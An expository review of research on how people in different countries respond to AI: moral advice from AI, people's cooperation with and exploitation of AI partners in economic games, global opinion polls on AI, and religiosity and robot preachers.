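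The greater influence of deontological advice has at least two possible explanations. People may trust such advice more, or more of them may start out disagreeing with it, which leaves more who could be persuaded. If 80% of people accept a sacrifice before hearing any advice, four times as many could switch to rejecting it as could switch to accepting it. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff asked people to decide before and after receiving advice. In sacrificial dilemmas, those who had first made a utilitarian judgment were particularly likely to abandon it when the advisor disagreed. This favors the first explanation because it concerns how easily people gave up their initial view, regardless of how many held it.

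A smaller comparison between India and countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, also found that people can trust one kind of advisor more without being more influenced by it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Indian participants had more confidence in human advisors' abilities, while OECD participants had more confidence in AI advisors' abilities. But both groups relied about equally on human and AI advisors. If this holds more widely, surveys of trust would exaggerate how differently the same advice affects people in different societies.

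How people respond to an AI's advice may also depend on which human it is compared with. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) found that people in both China and the United States trusted AI less than those close to them but more than distant others. Someone who prefers a sister's advice to a chatbot's might therefore still prefer the chatbot's to that of a philosopher they don't know.

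### Why distrusted advice still changes minds

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas to find out what people respond to in moral advice. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Each participant read advice that was either consistently selfish or consistently altruistic. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but half the participants believed the author was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

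Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the advice was attributed to a human or an AI made no significant difference to their answers. Participants did rate the human as more reliable than the AI (57.6 to 51.1), but this gap was only about a sixth of the one between altruistic advisors (73.0) and selfish ones (34.7).

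This study alone can't show that the two sources were equally persuasive. Based on the published statistics, the true difference in their influence could be around ten points in either direction, which is nearly as large as the effect of the advice. But other studies also suggest that the source matters little. Wolff found no meaningful difference between human and AI advice in any of four studies. In a 2023 experiment that Myers and Everett describe, ChatGPT's advice changed how acceptable people found the push in Footbridge, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human.

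Landes and colleagues then tested whether a bad reputation would weaken the advice's influence. Another 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with a program called AdviceAI, and answered again after seeing its recommendation. For half of them, the researchers instructed the program to give useless advice during the chat. One participant who asked about lazy teammates got the advice to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated this version at −33 and the good version at 38. Yet its recommendation on the dilemma changed participants' answers as much as the good version's did.

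In the third study, good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons at all, though absurd ones may have made the advice less effective. This suggests that people don't ignore the source of advice because they are weighing the arguments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar finding. Landes and colleagues think people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

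Most of these experiments gave participants advice whether they wanted it or not. Distrust might have more effect earlier, when people choose whom to ask. Still, people don't always choose the human's advice when they can compare the two. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. Participants, including scholars and clergy, rated GPT-4's advice about as useful as the columnist's, and 57% preferred GPT-4's in a direct choice.

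These studies may overestimate how readily people would follow a machine in their own lives, where their choices have real consequences. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis of advice in general. It found a strong preference for human advice when people had to decide whether to act on it, but the preference faded when they only had to evaluate it. A participant who moves a slider to show what a stranger should do with a laptop is closer to evaluating advice than to acting on it.

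People whose answers match a machine's advice may have changed their minds because of it, or they might have given the same answers anyway. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a Russian study, has a good design for separating the two. Participants responded to 18 moral dilemmas, either alone or under the influence of other people, an AI, or an AI that gave its reasoning. The researchers used a questionnaire about culturally specific ways of thinking and a control group's typical answers to choose suggested answers that mostly went against participants' usual moral views. If people give these answers more often in the AI group than in the control group, prior agreement is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the two AI groups shows whether giving reasons increases the AI's influence.

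### Trusting a machine and then exploiting it

Americans and Japanese cooperate with other people at similar rates in economic games. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports that about two thirds of people cooperated in a two-player experiment in 125 countries. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play games with AI partners to see whether people treat machines as they treat each other. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues gave two of those games to 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier research.

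In the Trust Game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then choose 70 points for each of them, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Against a partner who defects, for instance, defecting earns 30 points and cooperating earns 0.

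Each participant played one game once, with either a human or an AI. The researchers said the AI was being developed to care about outcomes much as humans do, and they programmed it to cooperate as often as human players had. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Choice | US, with human | US, with AI | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
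| Trust Game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The second player's choice is the most revealing because the first player has already cooperated, so the second has no reason to fear betrayal. Americans repaid a human's trust 75% of the time but an AI's only 34%. American first players did trust the AI, and 78% left their earnings to its decision. They expected it to be fair, but many Americans in the second role took advantage of it when it cooperated. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation. In their 2021 research, people cooperated less with AI only when cooperating less served their own interests.

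In Japan, the drop from 66% to 56% was small enough to be due to chance. Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation as absent there, which is too strong, because by their own calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mostly from the Trust Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

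The stakes were also low. A Japanese player who betrayed a partner in the Trust Game gained ¥60, or a little over 50 US cents. Some people who would be kind to a machine when betraying it would gain them so little might betray it for a month's wages.

### How much guilt explains

After each game, the players rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited an AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, while Japanese players felt about equally guilty after exploiting a human or a machine. Karpus and colleagues suggest that anticipating this discomfort may stop some Japanese players from exploiting machines, but they say the evidence is only correlational.

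These averages exclude everyone who cooperated, perhaps including those who would have felt guiltiest about exploiting the AI. This probably makes the difference between the countries look smaller than it is. Fewer Japanese than American second players exploited the AI, so the Japanese who did should have been especially unbothered by it, yet they reported more guilt than the Americans who did.

Still, guilt can't be the whole explanation. Japanese players felt guiltier about exploiting an AI than Americans did about exploiting a human, but Americans reciprocated more often with humans than Japanese players did with an AI. The guilt was not overwhelming either, since the Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their happiness at 5.1 out of 6. The figures better fit the narrower claim that people in each country exploit machines more readily than humans to the extent that they feel less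 bad about it.

### Animism, familiarity and other explanations

A popular explanation for Japanese attitudes to robots is animism, the belief that objects can have souls. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel pleasure and pain, and more willing to treat them as targets of moral judgment. Someone with these beliefs would have a reason to feel guilty about cheating a machine. But Karpus and colleagues didn't ask their own players whether they thought the AI could feel anything. They did ask about religiosity, which made no systematic difference to cooperation, though people can be sentimental about objects without being religious.

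Familiarity with robots is a less convincing explanation. Japan leads the world in supplying industrial robots, but a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and South Korea viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did, despite seeing more of them. The reviewers suggested that experience with robots had made people's expectations more realistic. Japanese players were also slightly less likely than Americans to expect the AI to cooperate, although this difference could be chance, so if they treated the AI better, it was not because they had a higher opinion of it.

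Either explanation might also lead us to expect similar behavior elsewhere in East Asia, but Karpus and colleagues cite a report that people in China find it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles in traffic than human-driven ones. The comparison is loose because the report concerns attitudes about traffic rather than choices in a game, but it counts against a general "Eastern" respect for machines.

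Other possible explanations are that Japanese players care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or that they more readily imagine a person who will benefit from the machine's earnings, although no such person existed in these games. Because the comparison covers only two countries, almost any difference between Japan and the United States could explain the result, including language or economic conditions.

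Karpus and colleagues nevertheless predict that, if the results carry over to real roads, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York, where people might push in front of them. This prediction has a weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge, because a driverless taxi may have a passenger and people share more with a computer when they know another human will receive its winnings. New Yorkers might therefore treat an occupied taxi better than American players treated an AI that could not use the points.

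American behavior toward machines may also change as the machines do. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that agents built on large language models can overcome people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans. The players in Japan made their choices in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few of them would have talked with an AI.

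## Opinion surveys on AI decisions across countries

Most of the experiments on advice and cooperation covered only one or two countries. Opinion polls cover far more people and countries, but most of their questions are about AI in general, and someone can like AI and still object to a computer deciding whether a defendant goes to prison.

### What the newest polls ask

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 in the United States. Across countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States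 and Italy. Excitement was highest in Israel, at 29%, but was not the most common answer in any country.

American opinion has hardly moved since. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew's newest international survey covers 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and inequality, and concerns that are especially widespread in high-income countries. The data appear to come from the spring survey of more than 45,000 people described in Pew's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026).

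A 2026 survey by Gallup and Microsoft, also in 37 countries, gives a more positive impression. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

The Pew and Gallup polls contradict each other less than they seem to. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern in a single answer, and many who felt both chose the middle option. Gallup compared how many people expressed each kind of feeling. Some of Gallup's most optimistic figures also leave out people who hadn't heard of AI. Among those who had, majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives.

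Two other large studies rely on online panels. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The polling firm Ipsos surveys people in about 30 countries about AI. In its 2025 survey, 52% agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous (Stanford HAI, 2026).

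The Global Dialogues, run by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, recruit about a thousand people from dozens of countries for each round. Participants write answers in their own words and vote on one another's, which can bring up concerns that no pollster thought to ask about. But a thousand people spread over 50 countries is an average of only 20 per country, far too few to compare countries.

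### How much more favorable emerging economies are

People in emerging economies tend to view AI more favorably than people in rich ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the survey. The table gives medians for Pew's nine middle-income and 16 high-income countries, and 2024 Ipsos results for countries near the two extremes.

| Survey and answer | Emerging economies | Rich economies |
|---|---|---|
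| Pew 2025, more excited | 16% | 15.5% |
| Pew 2025, more concerned | 31% | 36% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
| Ipsos 2024, more benefits than drawbacks | China 83%, Indonesia 80% | US 39%, Netherlands 36% |

In the Pew data, more people gave no answer in middle-income countries (a median of 10%) than in high-income ones (2%), which affects the comparison between them. Among people who did answer, median concern was about 34% in middle-income countries and 37% in high-income ones, and median excitement was about 19% and 16%. Middle-income countries therefore lean slightly more favorable on both measures.

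Even this small gap may not come from income. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, and by phone or online in every high-income country except Israel. If people give more positive answers face to face, the difference would look like an effect of income. Israel had the highest excitement of all 25 countries, which fits this explanation, although its large technology industry could also explain the result.

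A country's income is a poor guide to how concerned its people are about AI. Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans (48%), while South Koreans were the least concerned of all. In the 2026 survey, however, people in high-income countries were more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

Stanford HAI calls Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, and notes that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. This expectation may not always reflect enthusiasm, since a worker who expects to lose a job to AI could share it. Singapore is also one of the richest countries in the world, so an emerging economy can't explain its answers.

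### AI as judge, doctor and journalist

*Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 500 people in each country about AI working as a judge, doctor, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Overall, people feared AI judges most and AI journalists least. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Moral Machine.

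Dong and colleagues explain these fears as a mismatch between the traits a job needs and the traits AI seems able to have. Participants rated how much each job needs eight traits, including warmth, fairness, competence and imagination, and how much of each trait AI could have. Suppose someone thinks a judge needs 90 points of fairness out of 100, a journalist needs 60, and AI could have 50. The shortfall is 40 points for the judge and 10 for the journalist, so Dong and colleagues would expect this person to fear an AI judge more.

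On this account, people in one country may fear AI doctors more than people in another because they expect more warmth from any doctor or because they think AI is less capable of warmth. The results supported the researchers' preregistered prediction. Individuals were more afraid when there was a larger mismatch between what they thought a job required and what they thought AI could offer. Differences between countries in these perceptions also helped predict how their fears varied across the six jobs.

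However, the evidence is correlational, so a person who already dreads AI judges may call AI unfair for that reason. The theory also leaves out objections unrelated to traits. A defendant might believe that only a fellow citizen has the authority to send someone to prison, however fair the machine is.

Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. India's position is surprising because only 19% of Indians told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. Indians might welcome AI in daily life but fear it in a courtroom. The two studies also sampled different kinds of people, and Indian participants may have used the high end of the fear scale more freely. A national average on a question about AI in general is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to an AI judge. The order of the jobs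 within a country is more reliable, because a habit of giving high ratings affects all six jobs.

### Trading principles against each other

Nearly everyone will agree that AI should be private, fair and transparent if they don't have to give anything up for it. In a choice experiment, participants choose between products that differ in several features, so they must give up some features to get others. Researchers infer from many such choices how much each feature matters.

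In a simple version of the method, every feature has a weight, and a product's value V is the sum of the weights of its features. The chance of choosing product A over product B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A))

If option A protects privacy (weight 0.8), option B is environmentally sustainable (weight 0.3), and they are otherwise alike, people will choose A about 62% of the time.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The experiment covered AI systems for medicine, finance and education, and 11 principles that an earlier review had found in 84 published ethics frameworks. Participants generally gave most weight to privacy, fairness and transparency, and little to sustainability or solidarity. The weights differed meaningfully between countries and between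 uses.

The averages hide how little many participants cared about most of the principles. When Carroll and colleagues sorted participants by their pattern of choices, the largest of four groups, 47% of the sample, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers call this group ethically disengaged and suggest that its members leave ethics to regulators. That description may be too harsh, since people who rush through a survey can also look indifferent to nearly everything.

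The experiment had about 200 participants per country, so it is better evidence that preferences vary than of how the four countries rank. As in the Moral Machine, participants could choose only from the options offered. The 11 principles did not include obedience to religious law or respect for elders, for example.

*Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, by Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, compared 316 people in the UK with 323 Arabs in the Gulf states. Participants read four scenarios in which an AI system had either low or high autonomy and a failure would be either minor or serious. They rated the system's risks, the positive changes it could bring and the ethical concerns it raised.

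In both groups, people who saw more risk had more ethical concerns, and people who saw more benefit had fewer. When the stakes were high, in both groups expected benefits also weakened the link between risk and concern. Rahman and colleagues describe the cultural differences as modest.

The two groups could still disagree about how risky a given system is, because the similarity is mainly in how people's ratings relate to one another, as in the comparison of Iranian and American judgments of everyday wrongs. Recruitment also favored similarity, because all respondents answered online, were aged 18 to 60 and already knew something about AI. Older Saudis who had never used a chatbot might have answered quite differently.

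### Control over AI or connection with it

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined the relationship people want with AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it. They were also more likely to prefer AI with the capacity to influence people. African Americans resembled each of the other groups in some respects.

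Ge and colleagues relate this to two models of the self. In one, a person is separate from their surroundings and acts on them, so a good machine is a tool. In the other, a person is part of a web of relationships that can include machines. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and two surveys can't establish a general contrast between East and West. Americans also differed among themselves, so a country shouldn't be treated as having a single view. If the result holds up, a question about how much control humans should have over AI would measure a central concern for some people and a secondary one for others.

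### What distorts the comparisons

A habit of agreeing with any statement can inflate poll results too. Suppose half the people in each of two countries think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but in one country a fifth of people agree with every statement. The poll there will show 60% agreement, because half of those habitual agreers don't hold the view but agree anyway. Researchers can detect the habit by also asking about the opposite statement. If 60% agree that benefits outweigh drawbacks and 60% agree that drawbacks outweigh benefits, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

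Pew's question is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't ask respondents to agree with a statement. This may be one reason Pew found a much smaller gap between rich and emerging economies than Ipsos did. A preference for the ends of a scale and a lack of measurement invariance can distort polls just as they distort moral questionnaires.

Online samples distort comparisons most in poorer countries. In Kenya, 49% of the people Pew interviewed in person had heard nothing about AI, and few of them would be on an online panel. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI. If, for example, such people make up a quarter of a country and 30% of them are excited, compared with 10% of everyone else, the national figure is 15%, but an online panel of constant users would produce a figure of 30%. In a rich country where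 most people are online, the same method would cause a smaller error.

Even when samples are good, countries differ in how much people have heard about AI. In Pew's survey, awareness of AI rose steeply with national income (a correlation of 0.81). Only 46% of Indian adults reported having heard even a little about AI, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it effectively, so at least 43% expressed this trust without having reported hearing of AI. The interviewer had given them a one-sentence description, but their answers probably reflect their view of India's government more than their view of AI. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's regulation of AI than other people did.

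Heavier AI use can also go with more positive attitudes within a country but with more worry when countries are compared. Gallup found that people who use AI more generally trust it more and feel more positive about it, though it can't tell whether use builds trust or trust leads to use. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports high levels of worry in Western countries, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada and the UK were near the top, but that results for Germany and France were not yet available.

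In some countries, people may also be afraid to answer honestly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) tested this with list experiments. Half the participants see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of any one statement. If the average is 2.0 for the first group and 2.6 for the second, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. When asked directly, over 90% of participants said they supported the Chinese Communist Party, but the list experiments estimated support at between 50% and 70%.

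Opinions about AI are less dangerous to express in China than opinions about the party, so self-censorship probably inflates the country's high Ipsos score less than it inflates approval of the party. The risk is greater for questions about how police or courts use AI, since criticizing that use means criticizing the state. Censorship also limits what people know. Someone who has never seen a critical report about an AI system can sincerely approve of it, and a list experiment does not correct for this.

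### Expecting benefit and approving of a decision

Most of these polls measure whether people feel excited about AI, expect good results from it or trust it, rather than their moral judgments about what a machine should be allowed to decide. Gallup's trust question covered only whether AI gives accurate information. A person can expect AI judges to be quicker and more consistent than human ones and still think it wrong for a machine to sentence anyone, while someone who expects no benefit from an AI judge may have no moral objection to using one.

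*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that Americans are generally open to AI handling medical tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but largely don't want it to operate without human oversight. A poll that asked only about openness to medical AI would not have shown that people want this oversight. The report also finds that 47% of Americans think AI will make relationships between patients and doctors worse, while 10% think it will make them better.

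People can want human oversight of AI for practical rather than moral reasons. Some want a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis because they think AI makes mistakes, and they might drop the demand if AI became more accurate. Others believe a human should answer for a decision about someone's life, and better accuracy would not change their minds. Pollsters could separate these views by asking whether an AI that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor should be allowed to decide alone. The large international polls described here mostly measure expectations, so they can't show whether people in Indonesia and the Netherlands disagree about what machines should be allowed to decide or only about how well machines will do it.

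## Religiosity and attitudes toward AI in moral, spiritual and clerical roles

Some people would object to an AI judge or doctor no matter how accurate it was, and religion is one possible reason. Someone who believes that only humans have souls may think that no machine should send a person to prison, let alone preach or hear confession. Researchers have tested such ideas by comparing people's attitudes toward AI with their religiosity, meaning how religious they are by self-description, belief or practice.

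### Religious visitors to the Moral Machine

The largest dataset comes from the Moral Machine visitors who answered questions about themselves. Awad and colleagues found that visitors one standard deviation more religious than average were 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets and 0.06 more inclined to spare pedestrians. They were also 0.08 less inclined to spare people crossing legally and 0.06 less inclined to spare fit characters. An effect of 0.09 corresponds to at most nine choices in 100, and religiosity didn't reverse any preference.

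The result for humans is unsurprising, since many religions give people a special place in creation. Religious people also tend to score higher on respect for authority, which makes the result for legal crossing odd. That result may reflect where religious visitors live more than their faith. Visitors from countries with a weak rule of law put less weight on legal crossing, so if many religious visitors came from such countries, they would seem less concerned about the law whatever their religion taught.

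### Fearing AI and asking it for advice

Survey results are mixed on whether religious people are more or less open to AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and more likely to consider it a threat in a survey of 411 religious Americans. The paper suggests that moral objections to interfering with nature, or "playing God", may be part of the reason. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) also reports that religious people in the United States and around the world were less favorable to automation than nonreligious people, even after controlling for attitudes to science.

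*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that more religious Americans reported seeking moral advice from a chatbot more often. In two studies with 695 participants in total, how often people sought this advice correlated at 0.21 and 0.27 with self-rated religiosity, and at 0.31 and 0.33 with how often they prayed and attended services. The correlations held after controlling for age, education, income and politics.

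Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general. Zheng and colleagues also asked about 13 sources of advice that were neither religious nor AI. The general habit of seeking advice accounted for about 70% of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots in the first study, and about 45% in the second. Religious people were also somewhat more willing to regard chatbots as moral authorities, but in the second study that difference was no longer significant after controlling for demographics. Seeing chatbots as humanlike did not help explain the link once the researchers considered all the explanations together.

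Part of the link could also reflect a habit of choosing high numbers, since participants reported praying, asking other people and asking chatbots on the same seven-point scale.

The negative and positive findings are compatible, because a person can fear what AI will do to society and still ask ChatGPT whether to forgive a friend. Recruitment may also help explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues recruited through an online platform that pays people to take surveys, so their religious participants were already comfortable with computers. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* reports that more religious students in Poland and the United Kingdom expressed more trust in AI, and students are also unusually familiar with technology. The Chilean sample probably included more people who rarely go online.

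### Does thinking about God increase trust in AI?

None of these surveys can show that religion causes an attitude toward AI. Karataş and Cutright (2023) tested for a causal effect in eight experiments with 2,462 people, reported in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. They prompted some participants to think about God, then measured how willing all participants were to consider recommendations from AI. The choices included food, mutual funds and dental procedures. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, also lists movies and romantic partners. Participants who had thought about God relied less on human recommendations and were more open to AI.

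Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so human recommendations appeal to them less. They also tested whether AI benefits from seeming as mysterious as God, and found no support for this. They report that data on robo-advisors (programs that manage investments) from 53,563 people in 21 countries fit their results. But the people in that dataset weren't prompted to think about God, so the data can't show that such thoughts made the difference.

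The experimental effect did not replicate when Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* According to FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, the effects in four of the five were correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and can't say why their results differed from the original ones.

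Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the replication may have failed because of how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Both explanations are plausible, since someone who ignores a request to think about God won't feel small, and someone who already likes AI has less room to change. But they were proposed after the replication failed, so confirming them would take a new experiment.

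*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two studies in Japan, in which 168 and 120 people wrote about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God made them feel smaller, the first step of the proposed mechanism, but it didn't change how they viewed human imperfection, AI-generated art or investment decisions involving AI. The paper attributes this to Japanese religion, in which people may see the divine as intimate and more nearly equal to themselves. But Moore and colleagues also failed to find the effect when they repeated the original experiments, so there may be no cultural difference to explain. The Japanese samples were also small enough to miss a modest effect.

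Even if the effect is real, it concerns products, dentists and dates, so it would not show that thinking about God makes people want moral guidance or sermons from a machine.

### Robot preachers in Kyoto, Singapore and online

Preaching may require belief in a way that recommending a good mutual fund, which a program can do, does not. Joseph Henrich argued that people adopt beliefs from those who prove their sincerity through risk or sacrifice. For example, someone who says a blue mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating it. Celibacy, dietary rules and frequent prayer may make clergy more convincing in the same way. Jackson, Yam and colleagues, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, reasoned that robots would lack this credibility because people think robots can neither believe nor suffer.

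The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, gives a 25-minute sermon. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors as they left either Mindar's building or a neighboring one where a human preached. Each visitor received ¥1,000 (about $8) and could donate any of it to the temple.

In the second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly chose which days a robot or a human would preach the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors each received five Singapore dollars and could donate some or all of it. In the third study, 274 American online workers, recruited as Christians, read a sermon that one of the researchers had written. The researchers told half of them that an AI program had produced it.

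| Setting | Credibility of the machine compared with a human | Religious commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 0.39 lower on a 5-point scale | 68% donated after the robot, 80% after the human |
| Singapore | 1.15 lower on a 5-point scale | Donations about a quarter lower after the robot |
| Online | 3.15 lower on a 10-point scale | 5.4 out of 10 for the AI sermon, 6.4 for the human one |

In Singapore, visitors who heard the robot were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple and slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message.

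The studies partly make up for one another's weaknesses. In Kyoto, visitors weren't randomly assigned to a preacher, and the sermons differed. Only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's, though the gap in donations remained after controls for belief. The Singapore study used random assignment and the same sermon, but it randomized days rather than people, over only two weeks. Visitors on the same day share the weather, the crowd and the temple staff, so they are not fully independent data points. The analysis treated them as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The online study randomized individuals, but they only predicted how they would feel if they heard the sermon at their own place of worship.

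All three results point the same way, so robot preachers probably weaken commitment, at least in the short term. It is less clear that this happens because robots can't believe what they preach. The credibility scale asked whether the preacher believed the sermon, so a robot was almost certain to score low. In Kyoto, the gap in donations did not detectably depend on how credible visitors found Mindar, and it was concentrated among people who found human preachers highly credible. In Singapore, lower donations were associated with doubts about the temple, not about the robot itself. Visitors may have thought less of a temple that let a machine preach. Online, participants also found the AI less likable, which explained part of the difference.

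### What believers do with AI and what they approve of

Unlike Mindar, a chatbot that helps someone find a Bible verse doesn't need to be devout, and many people already use chatbots this way. Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026) reports figures from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, for the year to September 2026. About 45% of the questions were about Islam and 34% about Christianity. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so 70 million questions a week is roughly one for every 13 users.

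These figures count questions and don't show how many of the people asking are believers. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some people may be asking about a faith other than their own. A student with homework on Ramadan and a Muslim unsure whether to fast while ill would both count as asking about Islam.

Among practicing Christians in the United States, trust in AI for spiritual help is more common than recent use. Barna, a company that studies religion, surveyed 1,514 American adults online in November 2025. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* (2026) reports that 48% of practicing Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. Barna's *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly* adds that only about a third had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about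 the Bible in the past month.

They were also worried. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports that 65% feared AI would become a substitute for God and 72% feared it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. If these percentages and the 48% describe the same group, at least 13% trusted AI with their spiritual growth while fearing it would take God's place. The Vatican has similarly warned against putting artifacts in the place of God, which may explain some of the concern among Catholics. Protestants have no reason to follow the Vatican, but 61% of Protestant churchgoers in a Lifeway Research survey described by Christianity Daily were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

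Americans as a whole are less accepting than practicing Christians appear to be. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73% want AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. That figure comes from the Pew Research Center, which recruited respondents by randomly sampling home addresses, so it should represent the public better than Barna's online sample, which may include too many AI users. Still, the two surveys' results for the general public are fairly close. In Barna's research, nearly one in three adults, and two in five younger adults, considered AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's.

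Not using AI doesn't imply disapproval either. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports that about two thirds of some 6,000 American congregational leaders surveyed said their congregation never used generative AI. In most of those congregations, the subject had not come up. When a smaller group explained their views in their own words, theological objections were the least common reason for not using AI, far behind environmental and ethical ones. Congregation size was the best predictor of use. Among congregations with 50 or fewer worshippers, 79% never used AI, compared with 24% of those with more than 250. A small church with no office staff may have little use for it.

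People are more divided when AI does part of the clergy's work. Lifeway found that 44% of Protestant churchgoers approved of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% disapproved. The question was about AI helping a human preacher, who could still believe every word of the sermon, so it is a much milder case than Mindar.

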